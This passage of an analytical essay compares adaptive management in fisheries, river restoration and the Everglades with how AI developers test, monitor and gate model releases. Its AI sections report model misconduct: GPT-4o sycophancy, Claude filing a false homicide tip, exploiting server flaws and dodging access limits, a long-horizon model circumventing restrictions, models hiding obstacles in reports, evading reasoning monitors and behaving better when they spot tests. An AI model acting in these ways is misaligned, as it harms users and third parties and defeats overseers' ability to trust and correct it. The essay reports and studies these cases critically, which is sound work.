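More than 2,000 of the projects would be hard to evaluate even now because they lack a usable location, so even a funded researcher would not know where to count the fish. Katz and colleagues also found that the cheapest kinds of project were the most common, which suggests that cost influenced the choice of work more than ecological need did. Nobody could check this properly without knowing which projects had helped.

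The pattern extended beyond the salmon regions. Bernhardt, Sudduth and colleagues (2007) interviewed 317 managers of river restoration projects across the United States, where such work cost more than a billion dollars a year. Damage to the ecosystem had usually prompted the projects, but managers most often judged success by the river's appearance and by public opinion. These are easy to observe, but they can improve while fish populations continue to decline.

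### How catch rates hid the loss of the cod

The easiest measurement to collect in a fishery is the catch rate, the amount of fish a boat catches per hour or day of fishing, because crews already record it. Walters warned that catch rates tend to make a stock look larger and more productive than it is, even though it seems reasonable to expect that half as many fish will mean half the catch for the same effort.

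In a hypothetical sea divided into 100 equal squares, cod crowd together at 10,000 tonnes to a square whatever the size of the stock, so a shrinking stock leaves the outer squares empty. Trawlers go where the cod are and catch 2 tonnes an hour. A survey vessel tows its net in squares chosen at random, including empty ones. The managers see steady trawler catches and keep the yearly quota at 200,000 tonnes.

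| Stock (tonnes) | Squares with cod | Trawler catch (tonnes per hour) | Average survey catch (tonnes per hour) | Share of the stock taken by the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 500,000 | 50 | 2 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 250,000 | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |

The trawlers' records show no change until the cod are nearly gone. As the stock shrinks, the same quota takes a growing share of it, so the decline speeds up. The survey is right on average but noisy. With 50 tows and cod in only a quarter of the squares, its estimate would typically be off by about 25%, and a chance high estimate could look like a recovery.

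Real fish do not crowd together so neatly. Fisheries scientists often write the catch rate as q × Nᵇ, where N is the size of the stock, q is the efficiency of the boats, and b measures how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If b is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock, but if b is 0.2, a 90 per cent fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by only 37 per cent. If that fall takes ten years, and better sonar and nets raise q by 4 per cent a year, the catch rate drops by only 7 per cent, which a manager could easily put down to bad weather.

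Something like this happened to the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Foreign trawlers had taken enormous catches in the 1960s. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, which gave it control of most of the grounds, and government scientists expected the stock to rebuild. For much of the 1980s their assessments indicated that it was. They relied partly on research surveys, which varied a great deal from year to year, and partly on the catch rates of offshore trawlers, which stayed high as crews got better at finding cod and fished where the cod gathered.

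People who fished from small boats near the coast, however, saw their catches fall during the 1980s, and many of them blamed the trawlers. They could not follow the cod offshore, so their nets and traps worked a little like a survey at fixed places. Officials tended to attribute the poor inshore catches to cold water, which can keep cod away from the coast. This was plausible, and the trawlers' catch rates seemed to support it.

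In 1989 the scientists sharply lowered their estimate of the stock and concluded that fishing had been much heavier than intended. Under the usual formula, the quota would have been about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000. It closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. With small exceptions, the ban on commercial fishing lasted until 2024.

Misleading catch rates delayed the scientists' correction of the estimate for most of a decade, during which a smaller cut might have been enough. They do not explain the whole disaster, because heavy fishing continued for three years after the correction, and researchers still disagree about how much an unusually cold period added to the effects of fishing. More data of other kinds would not necessarily have solved the problem. Walters pointed out that detailed records of the fish's ages do not remove the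 bias in catch rates, since estimates of the total stock still depend heavily on the catch-rate trend.

### The GPT-4o update

An AI developer has far more data than the cod scientists had, but it can also rely too much on a measure that is easy to collect, such as users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly because users approved of it. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

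OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what the company knew beforehand:

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
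| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but releases did not yet have to pass a test for any of these problems. The company went ahead with the release because test results and user data were good, despite the experts' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

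The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI also used this kind of rating, among other measures, to judge its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will probably win it, so a good score was little evidence that the model deserved it. OpenAI did not make this point directly, but it did conclude that the new ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

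OpenAI reversed the update within about five days, while the scientists' mistake about the cod lasted years. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

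Speed mattered because so many people were exposed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. The fault was also easy to notice, since users can see flattery for themselves. If the update's main effect had been to make some people more dependent on the model over the following year, two days of monitoring would not have found it. OpenAI admitted in the statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

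OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. These changes should catch another model like this one, but they offer less protection against a fault that nobody has thought to list. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Its list of things to measure had therefore become outdated while the product was on sale.

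### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, missed some serious failures for months although it had kept full records of them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

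Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Those dates are 81 days apart, though some accounts describe a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

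The police had not known about the tip until then. When they searched their records, they found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. Little harm resulted, but that was because of the website's spam filter. The delay would have mattered much more if a detective had spent those weeks following a false lead.

Anthropic found most of the cases through a review of transcripts (written records of what its models did) that began in July. It started with tests of hacking ability and looked for the most serious incidents first, then widened the search to milder ones. That order was sensible, though it meant that the review reached a false police tip later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or in what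 share of runs Claude behaved this way. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the behaviour is rare, or whether the next model does it less. In response to what it found, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour.

An earlier search shows how a large review can miss something important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these in August only because they were gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and they discovered a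 fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of how well a search works. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and one that caught 80 per cent would do so about 41 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because the searchers already knew what they looked like.

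Anthropic shares this problem with OpenAI, where an outside review in 2026 found gaps in what the company monitored internally. Both companies are still far better placed than the restorers of salmon streams, because they can use stored records to measure later what they missed at the time, as long as they recorded the right activity. A biologist who didn't count the fish in 1995 can't count them now, but Anthropic could return to January's transcripts in August and read them in full.

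### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may behave well when it recognises a test and less well when it believes that its actions are real. Monitoring would then make its behaviour look better than it is, which could falsely reassure the developer. In a fishery, the closest parallel is that crews may fish differently when an official observer is on board. Some fish avoid nets, which makes counts less accurate, but they do not change their behaviour to produce the result that managers hope to see.

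Estimates of how often models recognise tests vary widely. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92. Because the models were asked to look for signs of a test, these scores don't show how often they do so unprompted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the true share may be higher. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

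These figures describe models from 2025, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests. The rate also depends on the test. An artificial story about a company with implausibly convenient secrets is probably much easier to recognise than the imitated coding sessions in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

How much this weakens the learning loop depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share g of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at rate r everywhere else. The measured rate is then (1 − g) × r. If g is 13 per cent, the true rate is about 1.15 times the measured one, a smaller error than the typical factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's forecasts. If g is 95 per cent, the true rate is 20 times the measured one.

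Comparisons between successive models can go wrong at much lower levels of recognition, as another invented example shows:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when the model believes the situation is real (per 100,000 replies) | 100 | 150 |
| Share of tests the model recognises | 20% | 70% |
| Misbehaviour measured in tests (per 100,000 replies) | 80 | 45 |

The developer would see misbehaviour fall by almost half when it had risen by half. The cod scientists faced a similar problem when the trawlers improved, because their measuring instrument changed along with what they wanted to measure. This is a serious difficulty for iterative deployment, which depends on comparing each model with the last. A safety measure that mainly taught a model to recognise tests would appear to have worked.

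A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model may take risks in what it believes is a simulation that it would not take otherwise. In the four incidents of unauthorized access, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Believing it was in a simulation does not seem to fully explain Claude's behaviour. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. One transcript can't show how common this is, but it suggests that developers should not excuse bad behaviour in a test by assuming that the model knew it was a test.

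Records of real use avoid much of the problem, because there is no test to recognise. A developer can compare them with its earlier test results, and if a model misbehaves more in real use, test recognition is one possible reason. For common faults such as flattery or invented facts, this check might take only a few days, and the faults might do limited harm in that time. The check doesn't help with failures so severe that a single real case would be a disaster. The developer has to rely mainly on tests for those, and a model capable of causing such a failure may also be unusually good at recognising tests.

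## Rules that turn findings into action

Managers can predict well, vary their actions and measure the results, and still carry on as before. Sometimes the law prevents a change, as with Europe's barnacle geese. More often they are free to change, but nobody agreed beforehand which results would require it.

When a fish count is low, the people who would lose from a smaller catch have a reason to doubt it. They can usually point to a real weakness, since every count has some, and waiting for another year of data then looks sensible. If a stock is falling by 10 per cent a year, it shrinks by only a tenth during each one-year delay, but by 47 per cent over six. Agreeing on a response in advance is easier, partly because nobody yet knows who will lose from it.

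The agreement has to allow for noise in the counts. Suppose counts of a healthy stock typically vary by 30 per cent, and managers promise to cut the catch whenever a count falls below 70 per cent of normal. They would make an unnecessary cut in about 16 per cent of years. If the stock halved, and the variation halved with it, a single count would reveal the fall 91 per cent of the time. Waiting for two low counts in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 2.5 per cent and still detect 83 per cent of real halvings, but it would delay the response by a year. Managers can discuss that trade-off much more calmly before the season starts than when boats are waiting to fish.

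### Catch limits set by formula

Fisheries managers call this kind of decision rule a harvest control rule, and it converts an estimate of the stock directly into a catch limit. In an invented example, a stock would reach 1,000,000 tonnes without fishing. The rule, similar in shape to some that American managers use on the Pacific coast, lets boats take 20 per cent of the stock while it is above 400,000 tonnes. Below that, the share falls in a straight line to zero at 100,000 tonnes. For a stock of B tonnes between those limits, the share is 20% × (B − 100,000) / 300,000.

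| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Share boats may take | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 20% | 120,000 |
| 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
| 300,000 | 13.3% | 40,000 |
| 200,000 | 6.7% | 13,300 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0 |

When the stock halves from 400,000 to 200,000 tonnes, the catch limit falls by five sixths, whereas a fixed quota like the one in the cod example would stay the same.

Scientists test such rules by simulation before anyone fishes under them, a practice called management strategy evaluation. One program simulates a fish stock, and another produces survey estimates of its size with realistic errors. The rule sets a catch using only the estimate, the first program removes that catch and lets the remaining fish grow, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. Scientists run the simulation hundreds of times for each of several rival models of the fish, then look for a rule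 that does tolerably well under all of them.

A small version needs only a calculator. The stock follows the standard growth curve, with a growth rate (r) of 0.4 and a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000,000 tonnes, and starts at a depleted 200,000 tonnes.

| Policy | Stock after ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 80,000 tonnes | None (it collapses in the seventh year) |
| The rule, with correct estimates | 462,000 |
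| The rule, with estimates 50% too high | 263,000 |

The last row shows why testing is needed. The rule prevents a collapse even with bad estimates, but the stock stops recovering at 263,000 tonnes. Managers would see estimates of about 394,000 tonnes and believe that the stock had nearly reached the level for full fishing. After seeing this result, they might choose a more cautious rule or pay for a better survey. However, a simulation can only expose errors that somebody thought to include.

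In 2011, the countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna adopted a formula for setting the total quota, which had been tested in simulations. The spawning stock was then about 5 per cent of its unfished size. By 2023 the stock had reached about 23 per cent, and the formula had allowed the quota to more than double. Earlier measures also helped, as the countries had already cut the quota in 2009 and clamped down on large unreported catches. The countries regularly check for exceptional circumstances, meaning conditions outside the range of the simulations, in which they may depart from the formula. They can therefore respond to surprises without reopening the whole agreement every year.

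A tested rule can still go unused. In 1994 the International Whaling Commission accepted a rule that had been thoroughly tested in simulations, but it has never used the rule to set a commercial quota because its members disagree about whether anyone should hunt whales at all. The Canadian government also overrode its usual formula for the northern cod in 1989.

### Floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam began holding back the Colorado River in 1963, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. It traps nearly all the sand that the river once carried into the canyon from upstream, and the sandbars along the banks have shrunk. Rafters camp on the bars, wind-blown sand from them helps protect archaeological sites, and young native fish shelter in the backwaters behind them. In 1997 the US Department of the Interior set up an adaptive management programme for the dam. A committee of federal agencies,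 states, Native American tribes, power customers and environmental groups advises the department, and a federal research centre does the monitoring.

In the first artificial flood, in spring 1996, operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for a week, roughly half the flow of a typical spring flood before the dam. Planners expected it to lift sand that had built up on the riverbed over years and drop it along the banks. The bars did grow, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of other bars, and a good deal of the gain washed away within months. Rubin, Topping and colleagues (2002) summed up the evidence in *Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis*. The river carries away most new sand from the tributaries within weeks or months instead of storing it for years, so a flood has to follow soon after a tributary delivers sand.

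Operators tried this in November 2004 and again in March 2008, with 60-hour floods. The bars grew where there was enough new sand. After the 2008 flood, young rainbow trout survived unusually well and their numbers rose sharply, which few people had planned for. Anglers value the trout, which were introduced to the river, but trout compete with and eat the humpback chub, a native fish then listed as endangered. Walters had observed in 1997 that proposals for experiments often expose basic conflicts over what people value in an ecosystem, and a single flood could please campers and anglers while putting the chub at risk.

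Until 2012 each flood needed its own environmental review. That year the department adopted a standing protocol. Scientists measure how much sand arrives during a set period from the Paria River, the first large tributary below the dam. A computer model then finds the largest flood that would not carry away more sand than has arrived, up to 1,270 cubic metres per second for 96 hours. Operators ran five floods under the protocol between 2012 and 2018, all in November, just after the summer storm season that supplies most of the sand. The bars tended to grow after each flood and erode between floods.

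The protocol came sixteen years after the first flood and ten years after the 2002 paper. Some of that time was well spent, because one flood would have been a weak basis for a permanent rule and the 2008 test revealed the problem with trout. But once the rule existed, operators could run a flood within months of the sand's arrival, and that contrast is the best evidence in this case for deciding in advance.

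Evaluators disagree about the programme. In *Surprise and opportunity for learning in Grand Canyon*, Melis and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that none of its large experiments had yet given managers an unambiguous prescription. They still counted the surprises as scientific successes, since wrong predictions had shown where the models needed to change. Susskind, Camacho and Schenk (2010) were harsher in *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon: A Cautionary Tale*, blaming the programme's design, including its lack of clear shared goals. Both judgments can be right, because the scientists learned a good deal but the committee had no agreed way to weigh sand against trout, chub and electricity. A clear finding about one of them therefore did not settle what to do.

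The protocol also left the final decision to officials. In autumn 2021 the Paria had delivered plenty of sand, but the department called off the flood because Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, was very low. A flood lowers the lake for a while, even though it doesn't change how much water leaves over the year, and officials worried about power generation. They held a 72-hour flood in April 2023, the first in more than four years. Inspectors later found damage in the outlet pipes used for the flood, and in spring 2025 officials decided against another, citing repairs to the pipes.

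Low water also caused warm water from near the lake's surface to pass through the dam, and in 2022 biologists found young smallmouth bass, another predator of the chub, in the river below. In 2024 the department approved releases of colder water from deep in the lake to discourage the bass from breeding, and operators began them that summer. Early monitoring was encouraging, but one season of data isn't enough to separate the effect of the releases from that of the weather. Two years is a long time to respond when a predator is spreading, though it was fast for this programme. Managers had a clear threat, a known temperature at which bass breed, and an existing plan they could amend.

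### What American courts have required

Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, warns in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that adaptive management can give agencies cover to put off politically controversial limits on economic activity. Doremus proposes that agencies formally analyse what they expect to learn, and what it would be worth, before they adopt the method, with outside experts reviewing the analysis for large programmes. An agency that could not say which finding would change its plans would have trouble passing this test.

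Judges have sometimes asked agencies for similar rules. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Ruhl and Fischman (2010) coined the term "a/m-lite" for the version of adaptive management that agencies mostly bring to court, a watered-down one that resembles improvised contingency planning. Their update, *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies* (2016), covered federal court opinions up to the start of 2015. The worst deficiencies judges found were unclear objectives and processes, a lack of monitoring thresholds, and no definition of what the agency would do when a threshold was crossed.

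*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*, a 2007 federal case in California, concerned the delta smelt, a small threatened fish that can die in the pumps that send water to farms and cities. Under the plan's triggers, a group of biologists would meet when measurements suggested danger to the smelt, and might recommend less pumping. But the water managers could reject the advice, and the plan did not require any particular action. The judge found that this gave too little certainty that anyone would protect the fish. Five years earlier, in a case about water use at an Arizona army base, another court had held that protective measures must be specific, certain to happen and subject to deadlines or other enforceable obligations.

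Both cases arose under the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardize a listed species. Courts have been more lenient under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to study the consequences of a decision but not to reach a particular one. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a plan for about 2,000 gas wells in Wyoming and considered adjustable protections a responsible answer to uncertainty. How firm a trigger must be therefore depends on what the law protects. This seems sensible, because a vague plan is tolerable when mistakes are small or easy to correct, but not when they could drive a species such as the smelt to extinction.

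The public can comment on a plan and challenge it in court because the plan eventually becomes final, but an adaptive plan is supposed to keep changing. An agency that fixed every trigger and response in advance would satisfy the judges but could not use much of what it learned. The tuna countries' provision for exceptional circumstances is one compromise. It fixes the usual response but allows countries to depart from it if they state a reason.

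### The AI companies' frameworks

AI developers have also written decision rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It rates a model High if the model could ease an existing route to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and Critical if it could open a new one. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model and during development of a Critical one. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

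Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards but does not by itself forbid a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model on 17 November 2026 with ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. The trigger is fairly firm, but the company judges whether its own response is enough. The plan for the delta smelt had the same weakness, though OpenAI did respond, with protections on the new model that it described as its strongest yet.

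The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI may also rewrite the framework itself. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

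The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a rule closer to a harvest limit. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies were doing. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular public reports on risk, some with outside review. *Time* reported that month that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

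Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It had also found that tests often didn't make clear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that one company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He worried that without sharp thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

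Changing a rule can be reasonable. The duck councils changed theirs after the wildlife service simulated the effect. Anthropic's finding that its tests were unclear was also a good reason to improve the thresholds. But its argument about competitors could have been made in 2023 and does not depend on anything it learned about its models. That argument also weakens the link between evidence and action. The old rule required a pause whenever a model had dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. The new rule requires one only if Anthropic is also ahead. In a close race its leaders may never be confident of that, so even clear evidence of danger could fail to trigger a pause.

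Both companies could test their release rules as fisheries scientists do. Each has records of its past launches, including the results available beforehand and the faults that appeared later. It could apply a proposed rule to those records and count how many bad releases the rule would have stopped and how many good ones it would have delayed. For example, a rule that delayed releases when expert testers were uneasy would have stopped the GPT-4o update, but the company would need a full count to learn how often such unease is a false alarm.

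### A model that OpenAI paused

Neither framework guarantees that a company will act on a bad result, but OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first case involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but when staff began to use this one, it often kept looking for a way around and sometimes found one. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked single actions, and some of the model's plans consisted of steps that each looked acceptable.

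OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not caught this. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and gave staff a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

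Limited internal use revealed a fault that tests had missed, as supporters of iterative deployment would predict. OpenAI then changed both the model and the monitoring, and did so quickly by the standards of Glen Canyon. The decision to restore access was less well supported. OpenAI's account includes neither a performance threshold set in advance for restoring access nor a figure for how much the safeguards improved. The replay also used incidents of the kind that had guided the repairs. A stronger test would have withheld some incidents from the people designing the safeguards.

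The quiet weeks afterwards are hard to interpret without knowing how much staff used the model. If they had run 1,000 sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30,000 such sessions, the upper limit would be about 1 in 10,000. OpenAI could have chosen an acceptable limit, calculated how many sessions it required, and widened access only after that many sessions without a serious failure.

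### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the incident to build a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September on the basis of this and other results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's safety tests. Within a week of the release, the company had added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

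The second case is OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and researchers expected a major improvement in tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorisation and one of reporting accurately what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

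OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a more capable product weeks before launch because of a pre-deployment evaluation. Most of the agencies in Walters's tallies did less with their own findings. It is harder to tell how bad the result was. If the first of the two evaluations was the test that GPT-6 Astra had passed perfectly, a single overstep would have been enough for the new model to score worse.

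Outside experts welcomed the decision and asked how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the company had not publicly defined staying within scope and authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause.

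By the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It had also begun to report results for a fault it calls "blocker deception", apparently a failure to admit that something had got in the way of a task. The term is missing from the contents of the September system card but appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, and in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The timing suggests that the trouble with GPT-6.1 prompted the new test, though OpenAI may have been working on it already.

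*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the system card, quotes OpenAI's main findings, which were mixed. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. None of the quoted findings describes a repair to the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1.

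OpenAI withheld one model partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. A consistent rule could explain both decisions if the decline in GPT-6.2 was smaller, or if OpenAI cared most about unauthorised actions, on which GPT-6.2 seems to have held steady. But a rule that no model may be worse than the last would have stopped both releases. OpenAI does not appear to have published what level of inaccurate reporting or unauthorised actions blocks a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set a limit in advance or decided case by case.

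Setting such a rule would not be difficult. Suppose the current model hides an obstacle in 4 per cent of the tasks where it meets one, and the company decides to block any successor that is clearly worse. A test with 1,000 tasks could easily miss a rise to 5 per cent, but one with 10,000 would clearly detect it. The company would have to set the number of tasks, the acceptable rate and the required confidence before it saw any results.

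A release rule would also need to require fresh tests for each new candidate. If a model that ought to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a company that tries five such models in turn has a 23 per cent chance of releasing one of them. The chance is higher if the company trains each candidate on the failures of the last and then repeats the same test.

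## Incentives, funding and outside review

A release rule does little good if the people who apply it are worse off for following it. Johnson and Pine argue that this is the usual problem in conservation, where adaptive management fails predictably because decision makers gain by hiding uncertainty and lose by admitting error. An official who says that a policy may not work invites criticism from superiors, lobby groups and the press. One who changes a policy because of new evidence implies that the earlier decision was wrong.

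### What officials gain by waiting

Walters described the same calculation in 1997. A large cut in fishing brings protests at once, while the harm from waiting comes later and is harder to blame on anyone. Officials can defend a delay as time for research. Some problems go away by themselves, and even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor. Lee noticed that good scientists follow up surprises, while agencies reward managers for steadily pursuing fixed objectives.

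Some people overstate their certainty for better reasons. Walters found that fisheries scientists often report stock estimates with more confidence than the data justify, because they expect the industry to demand a quota based on the highest estimate. If a stock could be between 60,000 and 150,000 tonnes, a quota of one fifth of the stock could be anything from 12,000 to 30,000 tonnes. Asking these scientists to be more open about uncertainty could therefore do harm, unless managers have already agreed which end of the range to use.

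Johnson and Pine add that the problem grows over time. Agencies that promote people for following procedure and avoiding conflict end up with leaders who are good at both, and such leaders are poorly suited to running experiments.

The argument is plausible, but Johnson and Pine base it on their own experience and earlier writing, without new data. They also count rigid rules, unstable funding and complicated committees among the causes, and with so many causes the argument could explain almost any failure. It is more convincing where similar proposals were rewarded differently and had different results.

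A fishery off north-west Australia was well suited to adaptive management. According to Lee, the scientist Keith Sainsbury began designing experiments there in 1988 and calculated that one set of them could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The results strongly supported one of four hypotheses, and regulators changed the rules. This took about ten years, but the industry affected by the experiment also stood to gain from it, and everyone could measure success the same way, by the value of the catch.

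### The Everglades

In the twentieth century, engineers drained much of the Florida Everglades and divided the rest with canals and levees. In 2000 Congress approved a plan of 68 projects to restore more natural water flows while still supplying water and preventing floods. The law made adaptive management part of the plan, and rules issued in 2003 directed the US Army Corps of Engineers to practise it. *‘Crown Jewel’ of Everglades Restoration Is Too Small, Report Says* (Green, 2026) puts the restoration effort at $27 billion. The restoration is therefore a test of whether a legal duty and a large budget are enough to make adaptive management work.

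It had to work in a wetland where some rare species had come to depend on the altered flows. Walters pointed out that the snail kite, an endangered bird of prey, was abundant in a pool that levees had created. The Cape Sable seaside sparrow had moved into areas that natural floods would have kept too wet for its nests. One of the sparrow's main populations fell from roughly 2,600 birds in 1992 to a few hundred soon afterwards, following a hurricane and large releases of water. From the late 1990s, water managers closed several gates for part of the year to keep the nests dry. The closures held more water to the north, where high levels harm land that the Miccosukee Tribe uses.

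An official who tried much larger flows would risk breaking the Endangered Species Act if sparrows drowned, but nobody faced a similar risk if wading birds failed to return. Walters feared that officials would settle for small changes, which might protect the sparrow but would not restore enough of the natural cycle for many wading birds to recover.

The 2000 law also required outside review. The National Academies, a non-profit institution that advises the government on science, have published a report every two years since 2004. The tenth, the National Academies' *Progress Toward Restoring the Everglades* (2024), compared attempts to change projects after Congress had approved them. Four of them show how much the reason for a change mattered:

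| Proposed change | Main reason | Estimated cost | Progress by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new warm-water refuge for manatees | Endangered Species Act | $5–20 million | Finished in about five years |
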